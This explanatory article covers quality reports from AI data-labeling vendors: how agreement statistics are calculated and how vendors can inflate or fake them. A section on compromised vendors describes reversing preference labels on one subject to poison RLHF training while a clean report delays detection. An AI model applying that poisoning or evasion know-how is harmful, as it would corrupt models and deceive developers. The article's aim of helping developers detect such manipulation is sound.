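# Falsified inter-annotator agreement and quality reports from labeling vendors

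## What do labeling vendors report about quality, and who does the calculating?

AI developers pay labeling vendors to have people label, rank or write training data. The vendor often sends a quality report with the data, giving figures for how consistently its workers answered, how they scored on test questions, and how much of the work a second person checked. Developers can use these figures to decide whether to accept a batch, pay for it and train on it. A report is falsified if its author knows it gives a false picture, either because someone made up the numbers or because someone chose which items to count and did not say so. As of December 2026, no public case shows an AI labeling vendor falsifying an agreement figure, but vendors' own pages show how much of the measuring they do themselves.

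One common product is the preference comparison, in which a worker, called an annotator, reads a request to a chatbot and two answers from a model, and says which answer is better. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) outlines how developers use these judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer combines the judgments if several people judged the same answers, then trains a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would score any answer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot toward answers that the reward model scores highly.

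### One batch, from instructions to delivery

The work begins with a contract and a set of instructions, both of which the developer can see in full. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the instructions as long documents of corner cases and priorities that the developer and vendor settle together. Data then arrives weekly, over about six weeks for a contract of roughly $500,000. The first weeks are mainly for calibration, and the developer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones.

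Next the vendor recruits annotators and assigns items to them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a project of this kind at the chipmaker NVIDIA, with more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The vendor Scale AI recruited and managed the annotators for general, science and coding questions, and a second vendor, Translated, handled other languages. NVIDIA required three to five independent annotators for every item. Only double-labelled items, which two or more people answer separately, can show whether annotators agree. A cheaper project might double-label one item in ten.

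A developer that has not asked for the records may see little about which annotator gave which label. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), preference datasets usually contain the prompt, the candidate answers, the label and often a timestamp. They do not reliably include annotator identities, and they often lack detailed logs of who received which task. The paper describes datasets available to researchers, so a developer with a good contract may have more.

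Annotators then label the data. In the NVIDIA project, they chose one of six grades, ranging from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", or marked neither answer as valid, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The raw label is what an annotator first submits. During labeling, the developer may see only a progress counter. Amazon's *Batch Details*, a help page for a managed labeling service, lists counts of total, completed, remaining and failed objects that clients could follow.

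A second person may check the work, and someone has to settle the items on which annotators disagree, a step called adjudication. The vendor Labelbox describes a version of this in *Inside the data factory* (2024). Two people label the same task without seeing each other's work, software compares the results, an expert decides where they differ, and the task goes back for rework if necessary. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) describes a process for marking personal information in text in which tasks with agreement below 85% go to arbitration. Adjudication leaves one final label per item, and the raw labels may survive only in the vendor's system.

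Developers get their first proper look at the data at delivery, and they may see only a small sample. In Amazon's service, the client could inspect a small sample, whose size was agreed in an initial call, or skip the inspection. According to Amazon, which set 30 June 2026 as the service's last day, the labels reached the client's storage only after the client had accepted the batch. *Sampling Portal*, documentation from another vendor, Sama, describes a typical case in which a project manager samples 10% of the week's tasks on a Friday, finds minor mistakes, approves the whole batch and sends it to the customer.

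The developer receives a file of labels from the vendor. *How to judge the quality of a vendor's preference data*, a guide from Label Studio, a maker of labeling software, gives the example of a well-formed file of 10,000 preference labels with every field filled in. Nothing in the format distinguishes expert judgment from people clicking through to meet a quota, which is why vendors also supply a quality report.

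### The three figures

**Inter-annotator agreement** measures how often annotators give the same answer to the same item. Labelbox calls this precision, meaning that answers are close together whether or not they are correct. It prefers Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for agreement expected by chance. On Labelbox's scale, 1 is perfect, 0.80 and above is satisfactory, and anything under 0.67 is poor. An agreement score also depends on what counts as agreement. *MENLO* (2025), a dataset of ratings in 47 language varieties, reports an overall agreement of 0.80, but it counts two ratings on a five-point scale as agreeing if they differ by no more than one point.

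**The gold-item score** is the percentage of correct answers an annotator gives on items whose answer is already known. Vendors can hide these items among ordinary work; CVAT, which sells both labeling software and labeling, calls them honeypots. Preference comparisons seldom come with a correct answer. Labelbox recommends creating one by taking the consensus of annotators and having highly trusted people verify it, which means that a vendor may both choose the test items and decide their correct answers. According to Scale AI's *Rapid Quality* guide, scores on most healthy projects centre on 70–80%, and a cluster around 90% can mean either that the instructions are clear or that the test items are too easy.

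**The review rate** is the share of delivered items that a second person reportedly checked, and it varies widely. For the dataset *HelpSteer* (2023), Scale AI gave every annotation at least two human reviews. The project leads of *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset, re-evaluated at least 15 of every 100 completed items, chosen at random. Sama (2025) announced a feature in October that cuts review from 100% of tasks to as little as 10%, and said that quality scores in pilot projects stayed above 95%. Sama's teams set the rate, or software adjusts it weekly, and customers don't need to configure or oversee anything.

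Reviewing a tenth of the work is not improper, and Sama issued a press release about it. But a customer who never asks will not know which rate applied to a given week's batch. Label Studio's guide says that review rates often drop under production pressure and that buyers rarely hear about it. The guide offers no data for this claim and also promotes its own data service.

Vendors also advertise the share of work that customers accept. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) gives a figure of 97% on the first pass, and Sama says customers accept 98% of first batches. Both figures come from marketing material, and even if accurate they are weak evidence of quality, because a customer who accepts a batch based on the vendor's report adds no independent judgment.

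### The vendor's conflict of interest

In the arrangements vendors describe, the vendor usually calculates the quality figures. Scale AI has AI agents check each annotation, sends edge cases to human experts, and combines measurements of the whole dataset into a composite score that customers receive in reports. CVAT tests its own annotators' output and gives the client "a detailed QA report".

A vendor's fee can depend on measured quality. Labelbox promises that customers "only pay for data that meets the agreed-upon Service Level Agreement", which sets targets for quality, throughput and efficiency. This protects customers if they do the measuring, but Labelbox does not say who measures. A vendor that measures its own work loses its fee if the result falls even slightly below the target, and it can decide which items to count. This conflict of interest gives a vendor a motive to inflate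 the result, but it is not evidence that any vendor has done so.

Some vendors let customers watch the figures on a live dashboard. This helps, but the figures depend on the dashboard's settings and calculation rules. Appen's *Dashboards in Quality Flow Projects* describes a dashboard where a user can deselect questions, and the software then recalculates overall accuracy without them. The acceptance rate doesn't change if a project owner rules that a checker was wrong and restores the annotator's original answer. Both features have ordinary uses, but someone who sees only a screenshot of the dashboard can't tell which questions the accuracy figure includes.

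A developer that receives only final labels cannot calculate any of the three figures. Agreement requires at least two answers to the same item, and the file has one. A gold-item score requires the annotators' raw answers and a list of the gold items, and a review rate requires a record of reviews. Digital Divide Data, another vendor, uses the term "partial providers" for companies that return raw labels and leave the curation to the customer's engineers. Curation is useful, and a customer may well want to pay for it, but a customer that receives only the curated version cannot check the vendor's figures.

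Customers can do some of the quality measurement themselves. After Scale AI's reviews of the 2023 dataset, NVIDIA ran its own quality check and filtered the annotations again, leaving 37,120 samples. *MENLO* recruited annotators through outside companies but built its own labeling tool, so more than 1,000 candidate annotators submitted their answers through software the researchers controlled. Scale AI offers customers a more limited check. According to its *Pro* documentation, they can audit a random sample of tasks, and the returned record then keeps the answer from before the audit. The record therefore shows what the customer corrected, but not any corrections Scale AI made earlier.

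Outsiders know little about how often customers take such steps. Lambert calls collecting this data one of the most opaque parts of the process. He also says data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what they had contracted to provide until the customer threatened legal or financial action. He names no company, and his complaint is about the data, not the quality figures.

### Error, selection and invention

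A vendor's quality figure can be wrong without being dishonest. Digital Divide Data's *What 99.5% Data Annotation Accuracy Actually Means in Production* attributes the gap between advertised and real quality mainly to measurement rather than misrepresentation by vendors. Its example is a dataset with 99.8% accuracy on common categories and 85% on rare ones, where the average looks excellent but the model fails on the rare cases. As a vendor, Digital Divide Data has obvious reasons to favour this explanation, but it is plausible because a high average can hide poor accuracy on rare categories without anyone lying.

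An invented example shows how alike the possibilities look from outside. Suppose a vendor delivers 10,000 comparisons, of which it double-labelled 1,000, and the two annotators chose the same answer on 720 of those. Agreement is 72%, but the report gives 85%. Here are some ways that could happen:

- An analyst's script reads the labels after reviewers have already settled 130 of the 280 disagreements, and so counts 850 matches in 1,000. Nobody noticed. This is an honest mistake.
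- A manager sets aside 200 items as "ambiguous", on which the annotators had agreed only 40 times. That leaves 680 matches in 800. Every number in the calculation is true, and the report does not mention the 200 items. This is undisclosed selection.
- Someone types 85%. No set of items produced it. This is outright invention.

The developer sees the same two digits in each case. The cases differ in what the report's author knew and disclosed. An honest mistake becomes a falsified report if the vendor discovers the mistake and uses the same script again the next month.

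Selecting annotations before calculating agreement can be legitimate if the selection is disclosed. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports very high agreement, 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, after heavy filtering. For each item, Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations closest together and dropped the item if those three differed by more than two points. They disclose this and give the filtering as one reason for the high figure. Readers can therefore tell that 0.89 describes agreement in the cleaned dataset, not agreement before filtering. If a vendor had sent only the number, most readers would have assumed it described all the original annotations.

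### What a compromised vendor gains from a clean report

A compromised vendor has a motive other than the fee, because its management, staff or systems serve someone who wants to harm or deceive the developer. It might, for instance, reverse the preferred answer in comparisons on one subject so that the model learns the wrong lesson there. A good report mainly gives such a vendor time. Developers respond to poor figures by sending a batch back or having their own staff read it, but they let a batch with good figures go into training. On the schedule that Lambert describes, the team hopes to see the data improving the model by week four or five, so delaying detection by a few weeks could let the vendor supply altered labels for most of a contract. By then, a developer that notices odd behaviour has many other possible causes to check, including its prompts, reward model and training settings,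 and a clean report gives its staff a reason to start with those.

A vendor may not need to falsify its quality report to hide altered labels. If someone alters one label in each of 200 items out of 10,000, spread evenly across subjects, overall agreement can change by at most about two percentage points, and an honest report would look nearly as good as before. But if all 200 items belong to a single subject with only 400 items, agreement on that subject could drop by as much as 50 percentage points, and a breakdown by subject would reveal the drop. The vendor would then have good reason to omit or change the breakdown.

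## How is agreement calculated, and what does a high figure show?

In the invented example above, the vendor double-labelled 1,000 comparisons, and its two annotators chose the same answer on 720 of them, or 72%. Whether that is impressive depends on how often they would have matched by luck, which in turn depends on how often each of them chose each answer. Suppose the counts were these:

| | Annotator 2 chose A | Annotator 2 chose B | Total |
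|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 chose A | 400 | 150 | 550 |
| Annotator 1 chose B | 130 | 320 | 450 |
| Total | 530 | 470 | 1,000 |

### From counts to a score

The simplest measure, percent agreement, is the number of matches divided by the number of items: (400 + 320) / 1,000 = 72%. It is easy to follow and works well for comparing batches of the same task, but badly for comparing different tasks. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey by Artstein and Poesio, reports that two people guessing evenly between two answers match half the time, but only a third of the time with three answers. A score of 72% is therefore a weaker result on a two-way choice than on a six-grade scale.

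Cohen's kappa corrects for the matches that luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The top of the fraction is the agreement the annotators reached beyond luck, and the bottom is the most they could have reached. Chance agreement comes from each annotator's own habits:

1. Annotator 1 chose A in 55% of items and annotator 2 did so in 53%. If neither had looked at the content, both would have chosen A in 0.55 × 0.53 = 29.15% of items.
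2. Both would have chosen B in 0.45 × 0.47 = 21.15% of items.
3. Chance agreement is the sum, 50.3%.
4. Kappa is (0.72 − 0.503) / (1 − 0.503) = 0.217 / 0.497, or 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The basic version is for two annotators who labelled the same items. Fleiss's kappa covers larger groups, and weighted kappa suits graded answers because it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With the common quadratic weights, the penalty for answers three grades apart is nine times the penalty for answers one grade apart. Weighted and unweighted kappas are not comparable, so a report that gives "kappa" without naming the version is hard to interpret.

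Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a short formula for alpha when two annotators choose between two answers and no labels are missing. Alpha is 1 − (n − 1) × d / (a × b), where n is the total number of labels, d is the number of disagreements, and a and b are the numbers of A and B labels. The example has 280 disagreements and 2,000 labels, of which 1,080 are A and 920 are B, so alpha is 1 − (1,999 × 280) / (1,080 × 920) = 0.437. Kappa is the same to three decimal places.

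Alpha is more useful when the data are untidy, because it accepts any number of annotators, graded or ungraded answers, and items that some annotators never saw. Someone still has to decide what a blank means. *KαLOS finds Consensus*, a paper on image labeling, ignores a blank if the annotator never received the image, but counts it as a disagreement if the annotator saw the image and marked nothing where a colleague marked something. Ignoring the second kind of blank as well would raise the score.

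Vendors typically have two annotators label a small part of the work and use their agreement to represent the rest, which a single annotator labelled. Artstein and Poesio prefer alpha for this purpose because it estimates chance agreement from all annotators' pooled answers, and so describes the labeling procedure rather than two particular people. They add that the choice of coefficient seldom changes the figure much. In the example, it doesn't change the figure at all.

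### When one answer dominates

Kappa can fall to zero even when almost every answer matches. In *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test scenarios for AI assistants were fair comparisons. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5%. But an annotator who accepts every pair will agree with the other on whichever 199 the other accepts, whatever the pairs contain. The agreement expected by chance is therefore also 99.5%, and kappa is 0.

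On another question in the same exercise, whether a request was natural and answerable, the two annotators accepted 397 and 394 of 400 scenarios and rejected different ones. They agreed on 97.75% of scenarios, slightly less than the 97.77% expected by chance, so kappa was −0.010. On a question where both accepted every scenario, kappa was undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. The same annotators reached 99.25% agreement and a kappa of 0.985 when they judged whether a user's stored preference applied to a scenario. For that question, the scenarios were designed so that about half called for each answer.

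The effect also appears at ordinary levels of agreement. If the example keeps its 280 disagreements but the annotators agree on A for 700 items and on B for only 20, percent agreement is still 72%. Chance agreement rises to 73.1%, and kappa drops from 0.44 to −0.04.

Artstein and Poesio defend kappa's tendency to be low when one category dominates. Reliable annotators can tell the categories apart, but when nearly every item belongs to one category, people can agree on most items without being able to do so. When the rare category is very small, kappa roughly equals the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. In a safety dataset where 1% of answers are harmful, that share is what a developer most wants to know. However, a low kappa does not prove that the labels are bad, because annotators can label most items in a lopsided dataset correctly and still score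 poorly. The table of counts gives more information than raw agreement or kappa alone.

Plain preference comparisons are less prone to the problem, because neither position on the screen should win much more often than the other. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an earlier NVIDIA dataset labelled through Scale AI, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5% (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024).

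### What the figure assumes about the labels

The formulas can be applied to any two columns of labels, even when the result is meaningless. Krippendorff's basic requirement is that the double-labelled data come from the same process as the rest. If a vendor's most experienced staff label the 1,000 shared comparisons and new recruits label the other 9,000 alone, the 72% agreement figure applies only to the experienced staff's labels.

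The annotators must also work independently. Artstein and Poesio list common practices that break this rule, such as discussing items, settling answers by majority vote, or consulting each other when the instructions don't cover a case. Labels produced in these ways can't be used to measure whether a second team would reach the same answers. This can happen unintentionally, for example through a shared chat channel for difficult items. If annotator 2 in the example could see annotator 1's answers and copied them on a random half of the items, agreement would rise from 72% to about 86%.

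The sample of items matters as much. In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two successful AI assistants had booked a ride more efficiently. Two annotators agreed 100% of the time on 17 pairs in which one assistant made the customer sit through more conversation. They agreed 78.3% of the time (kappa 0.658) on 23 pairs that differed only in the number of background look-ups. Pooling the two sets would give 87.5%. All three percentages are accurate, but a reader who sees only one cannot tell which pairs produced it.

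Small samples add uncertainty. If annotators agree on 72% of 1,000 items, the 95% confidence interval is about 69% to 75%, so random variation is unlikely to explain a reported 85%. For the 23 RideWay pairs, the interval is roughly 58% to 90%. Rare categories need larger samples. Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's advice that each category should be common enough in the sample to produce at least five matches by chance alone. A label that annotators use 5% of the time would match by chance in 0.25% of items, so five such matches would take about 2,000 double-labelled items, twice as many as in the example.

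Finally, the calculation needs raw labels, from before anyone reviewed, corrected or filtered them. The 2024 NVIDIA dataset shows how far later steps can move the figure:

- On the raw preferences, weighted kappa was 0.489.
- The researchers applied the same three-closest-answers filter as in their 2025 dataset, which removed 10% of tasks. A task with scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would lose the −3, and then drop out because the remaining scores span four points, twice the limit. Weighted kappa rose to 0.843.
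- They then removed tasks on which the remaining answers averaged out to no preference, 22% of samples, and reached 0.878.

Wang and colleagues filtered the data to avoid training on tasks where people's preference was unclear. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.389, calculated from individual annotators' answers in the same collection. This differs from Wang and colleagues' figure before filtering, possibly because the two papers used different rules about which items and answers to include.

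Review has a similar effect. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), where annotators rated single responses, weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 on the initial labels to 0.706 after the vendor put each annotation through at least two human reviews. The reviews may well have fixed real mistakes, but reviewers also raise agreement when they apply one view of the right answer to everyone's work. The second figure no longer measures how much annotators agree when they work independently.

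### Agreement and correctness

Two annotators who always pick the longer answer, without reading either, will agree on every comparison. Their kappa will be 1, the maximum, as long as the longer answer is sometimes A and sometimes B.

If every comparison in the example has one correct answer, 72% agreement is consistent with an average accuracy anywhere from 14% to 86%. Exactly one annotator is right on each of the 280 disagreements, so the average is 86% if both are right on all 720 matches and 14% if both are wrong on all of them. Nobody expects 14% from people who are trying, but the agreement figure alone does not rule it out.

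Annotators can make the same mistake for ordinary reasons. Khan, in *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, describes a Qure.ai project to transcribe calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. If all three annotators mishear the same muffled word, they agree perfectly and the transcript is wrong. The team decided that agreement was a poor measure for so small a group and scored its annotators on hidden gold items instead. In preference work, annotators can similarly misread the instructions in the same way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. If the developer meant the second, an annotator who always reads it the first way consistently judges the wrong quality, and a vendor that trains its whole workforce to read it that way could produce high agreement on those judgments.

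In *PairPref*, high agreement between annotators did not establish which labels were correct. The two annotators agreed 99.25% of the time on whether a stored preference applied, yet they both confirmed the original labels for only 180 of the 200 pairs. For 16 pairs, both chose the opposite label. The researchers had rewritten scenarios in 107 pairs before annotation, and all 16 reversals were among those, so the original labels were probably out of date. The researchers could find this only by comparing the new labels with the original ones, because the agreement figure would have been the same if the annotators had been wrong.

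High agreement also poorly predicts how well a model will learn from the data. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which models learned well from noisy labels if the disagreements followed no pattern. Labels with high agreement caused problems when the few disagreements followed a pattern, because the model could learn that pattern too. This matters when a vendor is compromised, because its altered labels would be few and all biased in the same direction.

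### What level is ordinary?

Recent datasets show roughly how much honest annotators agree. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupation, spending over an hour on each pair. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared long research reports, with three people judging each of 5,651 pairs. *SocialArena* (2026) collected preference judgments from three annotators per item, who chose from four labels. In *MKA* (2026), raters gave a pass or fail on specific requirements, many of them factual or numerical.

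| Source | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *SocialArena* | Preference, four possible labels | All three agreed on 39.2% of items |
| *GDPval* | Which piece of professional work is better | 71% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Which research report is better | 71.4%, Fleiss's kappa 0.428 |
| Han and colleagues | Which assistant was more efficient, hard pairs only | 78.3%, kappa 0.658 |
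| Lu and colleagues | Whether a reply is acceptable | 87.7%, kappa 0.728 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 dataset | Preference on six grades, after filtering | Weighted kappa 0.890 |
| *MKA* | Pass or fail on a stated requirement | 99.8%, Fleiss's kappa 0.996 |

The *SocialArena* figure is much lower than the others mostly because it counts only unanimous items and annotators had more labels to choose from. Two of the three annotators agreed on another 52.5% of items, so a pair of annotators agreed about 57% of the time on average. Correcting for chance, assuming guesses are spread evenly across four labels, gives about 0.42, almost the same as for the research reports.

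When people choose between two decent answers and nobody filters the results, percent agreement in the low 70s and a kappa a little above 0.4 are ordinary. These figures are low partly because the task is difficult. The research-report team had discarded weak reports beforehand so that only close comparisons remained, and kappa still ranged from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation. For a much easier task, such as checking whether a document contains a required number, 99.8% agreement is ordinary.

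Labelbox uses a scale on which anything under 0.67 is poor, so the research-report data would fail. That scale comes from Krippendorff's advice for content analysis, where researchers code texts to draw conclusions from them. He offered 0.67 very tentatively and later called even 0.80 a low standard. On a rival scale from medicine, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". Artstein and Poesio conclude that deciding what counts as adequate is "little more than a black art".

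An 85% agreement rate on open-ended comparisons is higher than usual, so a developer has reason to ask how it arose. The rate alone does not show falsification, because the pairs may have been easy, the annotators unusually well trained, or the labels already filtered.

### Should a developer want high agreement?

Some researchers object that measuring agreement treats disagreement as a defect. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, argues that disagreement often carries information about how people differ. It cites a study in which students and members of Chicago communities labeled social media posts from those communities. The students consistently saw less aggression than the community members did. A vendor that hired only students might report excellent agreement and miss what the community members knew.

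The review also argues that the way platforms pay can create artificial agreement. Annotators on crowd-work platforms report that clients reject their work and refuse to pay when their answers differ from the expected one, so some give the answer they think the client wants. A developer who pays for agreement may therefore get a high figure even when the vendor has done nothing dishonest.

Not all disagreement is valuable. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish people who hold different values from people who read the question differently and people who have no real opinion but answer anyway. The first kind of disagreement is worth keeping, the second calls for better instructions, and the third is noise. An agreement figure mixes all three. Asking the same person the same question again helps to separate them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons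 after three days and preferred the same response in only 68% of them. Where they had first called one response slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 comparisons. The experiment is small, but it suggests that two people with identical tastes would still disagree fairly often.

Removing noisy annotators can also change the final labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

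The objection applies mostly to questions of taste, politics and harm, and very little to whether a chatbot got a sum right. The agreement figure is still useful, because a sudden fall can reveal careless work or confusing instructions. But the objection is a reason not to set a high target and pay only when the vendor meets it. If a contract required 80% agreement, the honest vendor in the example would be in breach at 72%, even though OpenAI's professionals had an hour for each comparison and reached 71%.

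## How can a vendor make an agreement figure false or misleading?

A vendor that measures 72% agreement under a contract requiring 80% can retrain its annotators, rewrite the instructions or tell the developer that the target is unrealistic, but it can also change the figure. The methods below are ordered roughly from most to least false, and each also has an innocent form. Pooling a weak group with strong ones, for example, is less false than inventing a number, because every number the vendor reports may be true.

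Three of the methods change the counts from which the vendor calculates agreement. This is what they do to the 1,000 double-labelled comparisons in the example:

| | Both chose A | Only annotator 1 chose A | Only annotator 2 chose A | Both chose B | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest count | 400 | 150 | 130 | 320 | 72.0% | 0.44 |
| Vendor discards half the disagreements | 400 | 75 | 65 | 320 | 83.7% | 0.67 |
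| Vendor adjudicates 224 disagreements first | 512 | 30 | 26 | 432 | 94.4% | 0.89 |
| Annotator 2 copies 40% of answers | 460 | 90 | 78 | 372 | 83.2% | 0.66 |

### Inventing the number

The simplest method is to type a better figure into the report. This doesn't require changing any labels, so one person with access to the report can do it alone. A wrong figure can also be an innocent clerical error, such as when someone forgets to replace last month's figure in a template or a spreadsheet fails to update.

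Nobody can reproduce an invented figure from the labels, and sometimes the report alone can expose it. Agreement on 1,000 items is a whole number of matches divided by 1,000, so 85.27% is impossible. Agreement and kappa also limit each other. With two annotators and a two-way choice, 85% agreement caps kappa at about 0.71, because chance agreement can't fall much below 50%. If a report on such a task gives 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.80, the two figures can't come from the same set of labels.

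Figures can also be too steady. If true agreement stays at 85% and the vendor double-labels 1,000 items a week, chance alone will typically move the weekly figure by about one percentage point, so six weekly reports that all fall between 84.9% and 85.1% would be hard to believe. But a careful forger would invent a full table of counts with plausible variation, and detecting that would require checking the labels themselves.

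### Naming one statistic and calculating another

A vendor can calculate a figure correctly but report it under the wrong name. The crudest way is to write "0.72" where the contract asks for kappa, when 0.72 is percent agreement and kappa is 0.44.

A subtler method is to report how often annotators agree with the consensus instead of with each other. Suppose three people label each comparison and any two of them match 72% of the time on average. All three must then match on 58% of items, and two outvote the third on the other 42%. If the vendor compares each person's answer with the majority's, the match rate is 86%. This rate is higher partly because each person's vote helped decide the majority.

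Even experts who choose their statistics openly can get quite different figures from the same labels. For *Diverging Preferences*, three of the researchers classified why annotators had disagreed, and could give several reasons for one item. On 50 items from one dataset, kappa was 0.59 when only identical sets of reasons counted as a match, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 when overlapping sets got partial credit. The two figures fall on either side of Labelbox's 0.67 threshold, so whether these labels count as poor depends on the statistic. The paper reports both figures and how it calculated them.

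A vendor can easily mislabel an agreement figure by mistake, because people use "agreement", "reliability" and "consensus" loosely and software may do the same. Anyone who has the table of counts can apply the formula for the named statistic and see that the result differs, so a vendor that wants to keep the wrong name has a reason to leave the counts out.

### Double-labelling only easy items

Suppose a batch has 4,000 easy comparisons, on which annotators agree 90% of the time, and 6,000 hard ones, on which they agree 60% of the time. Double-labelling a random sample would show about 72% agreement. A vendor that double-labels only easy comparisons can report 90% without faking any labels or misapplying the formula. Kappa would be near 0.80 if the annotators choose A and B about equally often.

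To do this deliberately, the vendor has to know in advance where annotators will disagree. Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Minority Reports* that a platform can predict these disagreements fairly well. They had a professional labeling platform re-label about 212,000 image tasks several times, and used the logs to predict which planned answers would be in the minority. The main predictors were the ambiguity of the image, differences between workers, and fatigue during a shift.

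Their purpose was to save money, because an answer that the others outvote costs as much as any other and doesn't change the final label. In simulations, the platform could cancel 35% of repeat answers before anyone gave them and still keep more than 99.9% of the majority labels. But the same cancellations would also raise agreement. The paper gives a formula for the share of minority answers that remains:

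remaining share = p(1 − t) / [p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the original share of minority answers, t is the fraction of those that the platform correctly cancels, and f is the fraction of other answers that it cancels by mistake. If p = 20%, t = 60% and f = 10%, the platform cancels a fifth of all answers, and minority answers make up 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.72), or 10%, of those that remain. If workers answer yes-or-no questions independently, the chance that two of them match rises from 68% to 82%.

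In this case the evidence is in the assignment records, which would show second labels that the platform planned and then cancelled. The developer won't find discarded answers, because nobody gave them. Since it supplied the prompts, it can also compare the double-labelled items with the rest. If the double-labelled prompts are much shorter, or all come from two of the ten subjects, they aren't a random sample. That could be deliberate, or the vendor might have double-labelled the first files it received.

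### Discarding disagreements as invalid

In the table's second row, the vendor marks 140 of the 280 disagreements as invalid and leaves them out. The 720 matches are now 83.7% of the remaining 860 items. Chance agreement barely changes, from 50.3% to 50.4%, so kappa rises from 0.44 to 0.67, just high enough to no longer count as "poor" on Labelbox's scale.

Real projects have invalid items. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which AI models write and judge Chinese preference data. The researchers measured agreement on 300 comparisons, leaving out cases where the models failed to produce a usable score. They say this affected at most seven comparisons. Even if all seven had been disagreements, including them would have changed the figure by only about two percentage points. A reader can do the same check on the vendor's report only if it mentions the 140 exclusions.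 If all 140 were disagreements, agreement was 720 out of 1,000.

The share of disagreements among the excluded items is also informative. Annotators who can't make sense of a comparison will guess, and two people guessing between A and B match about half the time. Among 140 truly unreadable comparisons there should be about 70 matches, and removing all 140 would raise agreement only to 75.6%. If every excluded item is a disagreement, someone selected the items after seeing the answers. This can be innocent, because many vendors send only disagreements to a reviewer. A reviewer who honestly rejects broken items then never sees the broken ones on which the annotators happened to match, so the agreement figure still comes out too high.

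A vendor can also raise its agreement figure by excluding workers. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and AI models interpret "they", disregarded 23 of its 41 crowdworkers for inattention and poor work. Dropping careless workers is sensible, and failing a test with known answers is evidence of carelessness. But if the vendor removes workers for disagreeing with their colleagues, agreement will rise even if those workers were the careful ones.

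### NVIDIA's disclosed selection

NVIDIA's datasets show how much selecting ratings can raise agreement, even when a reputable team does it openly. For *HelpSteer2*, the 2024 dataset of ratings for single responses, three of Scale AI's annotators first rated each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points on a five-point scale, two more people rated it, and only the three closest ratings were kept. Scale AI also removed the work of annotators it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others. NVIDIA then dropped about 10% of samples because the remaining ratings still differed by more than two points.

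Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during Scale AI's work and ended at 0.791. For coherence, it rose from 0.169 to 0.428. Together, NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of the annotations. They also clarified the instructions along the way, so some of the improvement was probably real, but the figures don't show how much.

Keeping only the closest answers can produce high agreement even when the answers are random. If five people toss coins to choose between A and B, at least three of them always match. A vendor that keeps those three answers can report 100% agreement and a kappa of 1. The effect was much weaker in *HelpSteer2*, where annotators chose from five grades and samples had an average of 3.41 annotators, but it still raised agreement.

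NVIDIA filtered its later preference datasets in much the same way. Wang and colleagues state the rule and its threshold each time, and the 2024 papers also report agreement before and after filtering and the share of samples removed. NVIDIA staff then helped produce *Diverging Preferences*, which released the individual *HelpSteer2* ratings, including those the filter had removed. It found that annotators favoured different responses in 24% of pairs. Across this and another dataset, it traced more than 75% of disagreements to influences such as a response's length or an unclear request. The filter had therefore removed many real differences in taste as well as mistakes, and outsiders could discover this because the discarded ratings still existed.

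The 2025 release is less complete. NVIDIA says it contains individual preferences from up to three annotators per item, although three to five people judged each one. Outsiders can therefore recalculate agreement only among the answers that NVIDIA kept.

A vendor that followed the same steps but sent only "0.79", knowing the developer would read it as agreement among the original ratings, would be falsifying its report.

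### Measuring after adjudication

In the table's third row, reviewers settle 224 of the 280 disagreements before anyone calculates agreement. They choose A half the time, and the vendor's system replaces both annotators' answers with the reviewer's. That leaves 56 disagreements, so agreement is 94.4% and kappa is 0.89. The reviewers' choices hardly affect kappa, which would be 0.88 if they chose A every time. These reviews are real, unlike false review marks, which record checks that nobody made.

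Researchers routinely adjudicate disagreements. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) separately sorted people's answers to a survey question into themes. Their agreement was 0.65 on a measure suited to answers with several themes. They then discussed every remaining conflict until none was left, which necessarily raised agreement to 100%. They published both figures, but only the first describes how consistently two people apply the themes.

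A vendor can also do this by accident, through a mistake of timing. If the system kept the raw labels, they will show 280 disagreements where the report implies 56. If it overwrote them, the event log may still show that two people's answers to the same item changed at the same moment, hours after they were submitted. If the vendor kept neither the raw labels nor the log, the delivered labels look like the work of two people who nearly always agree.

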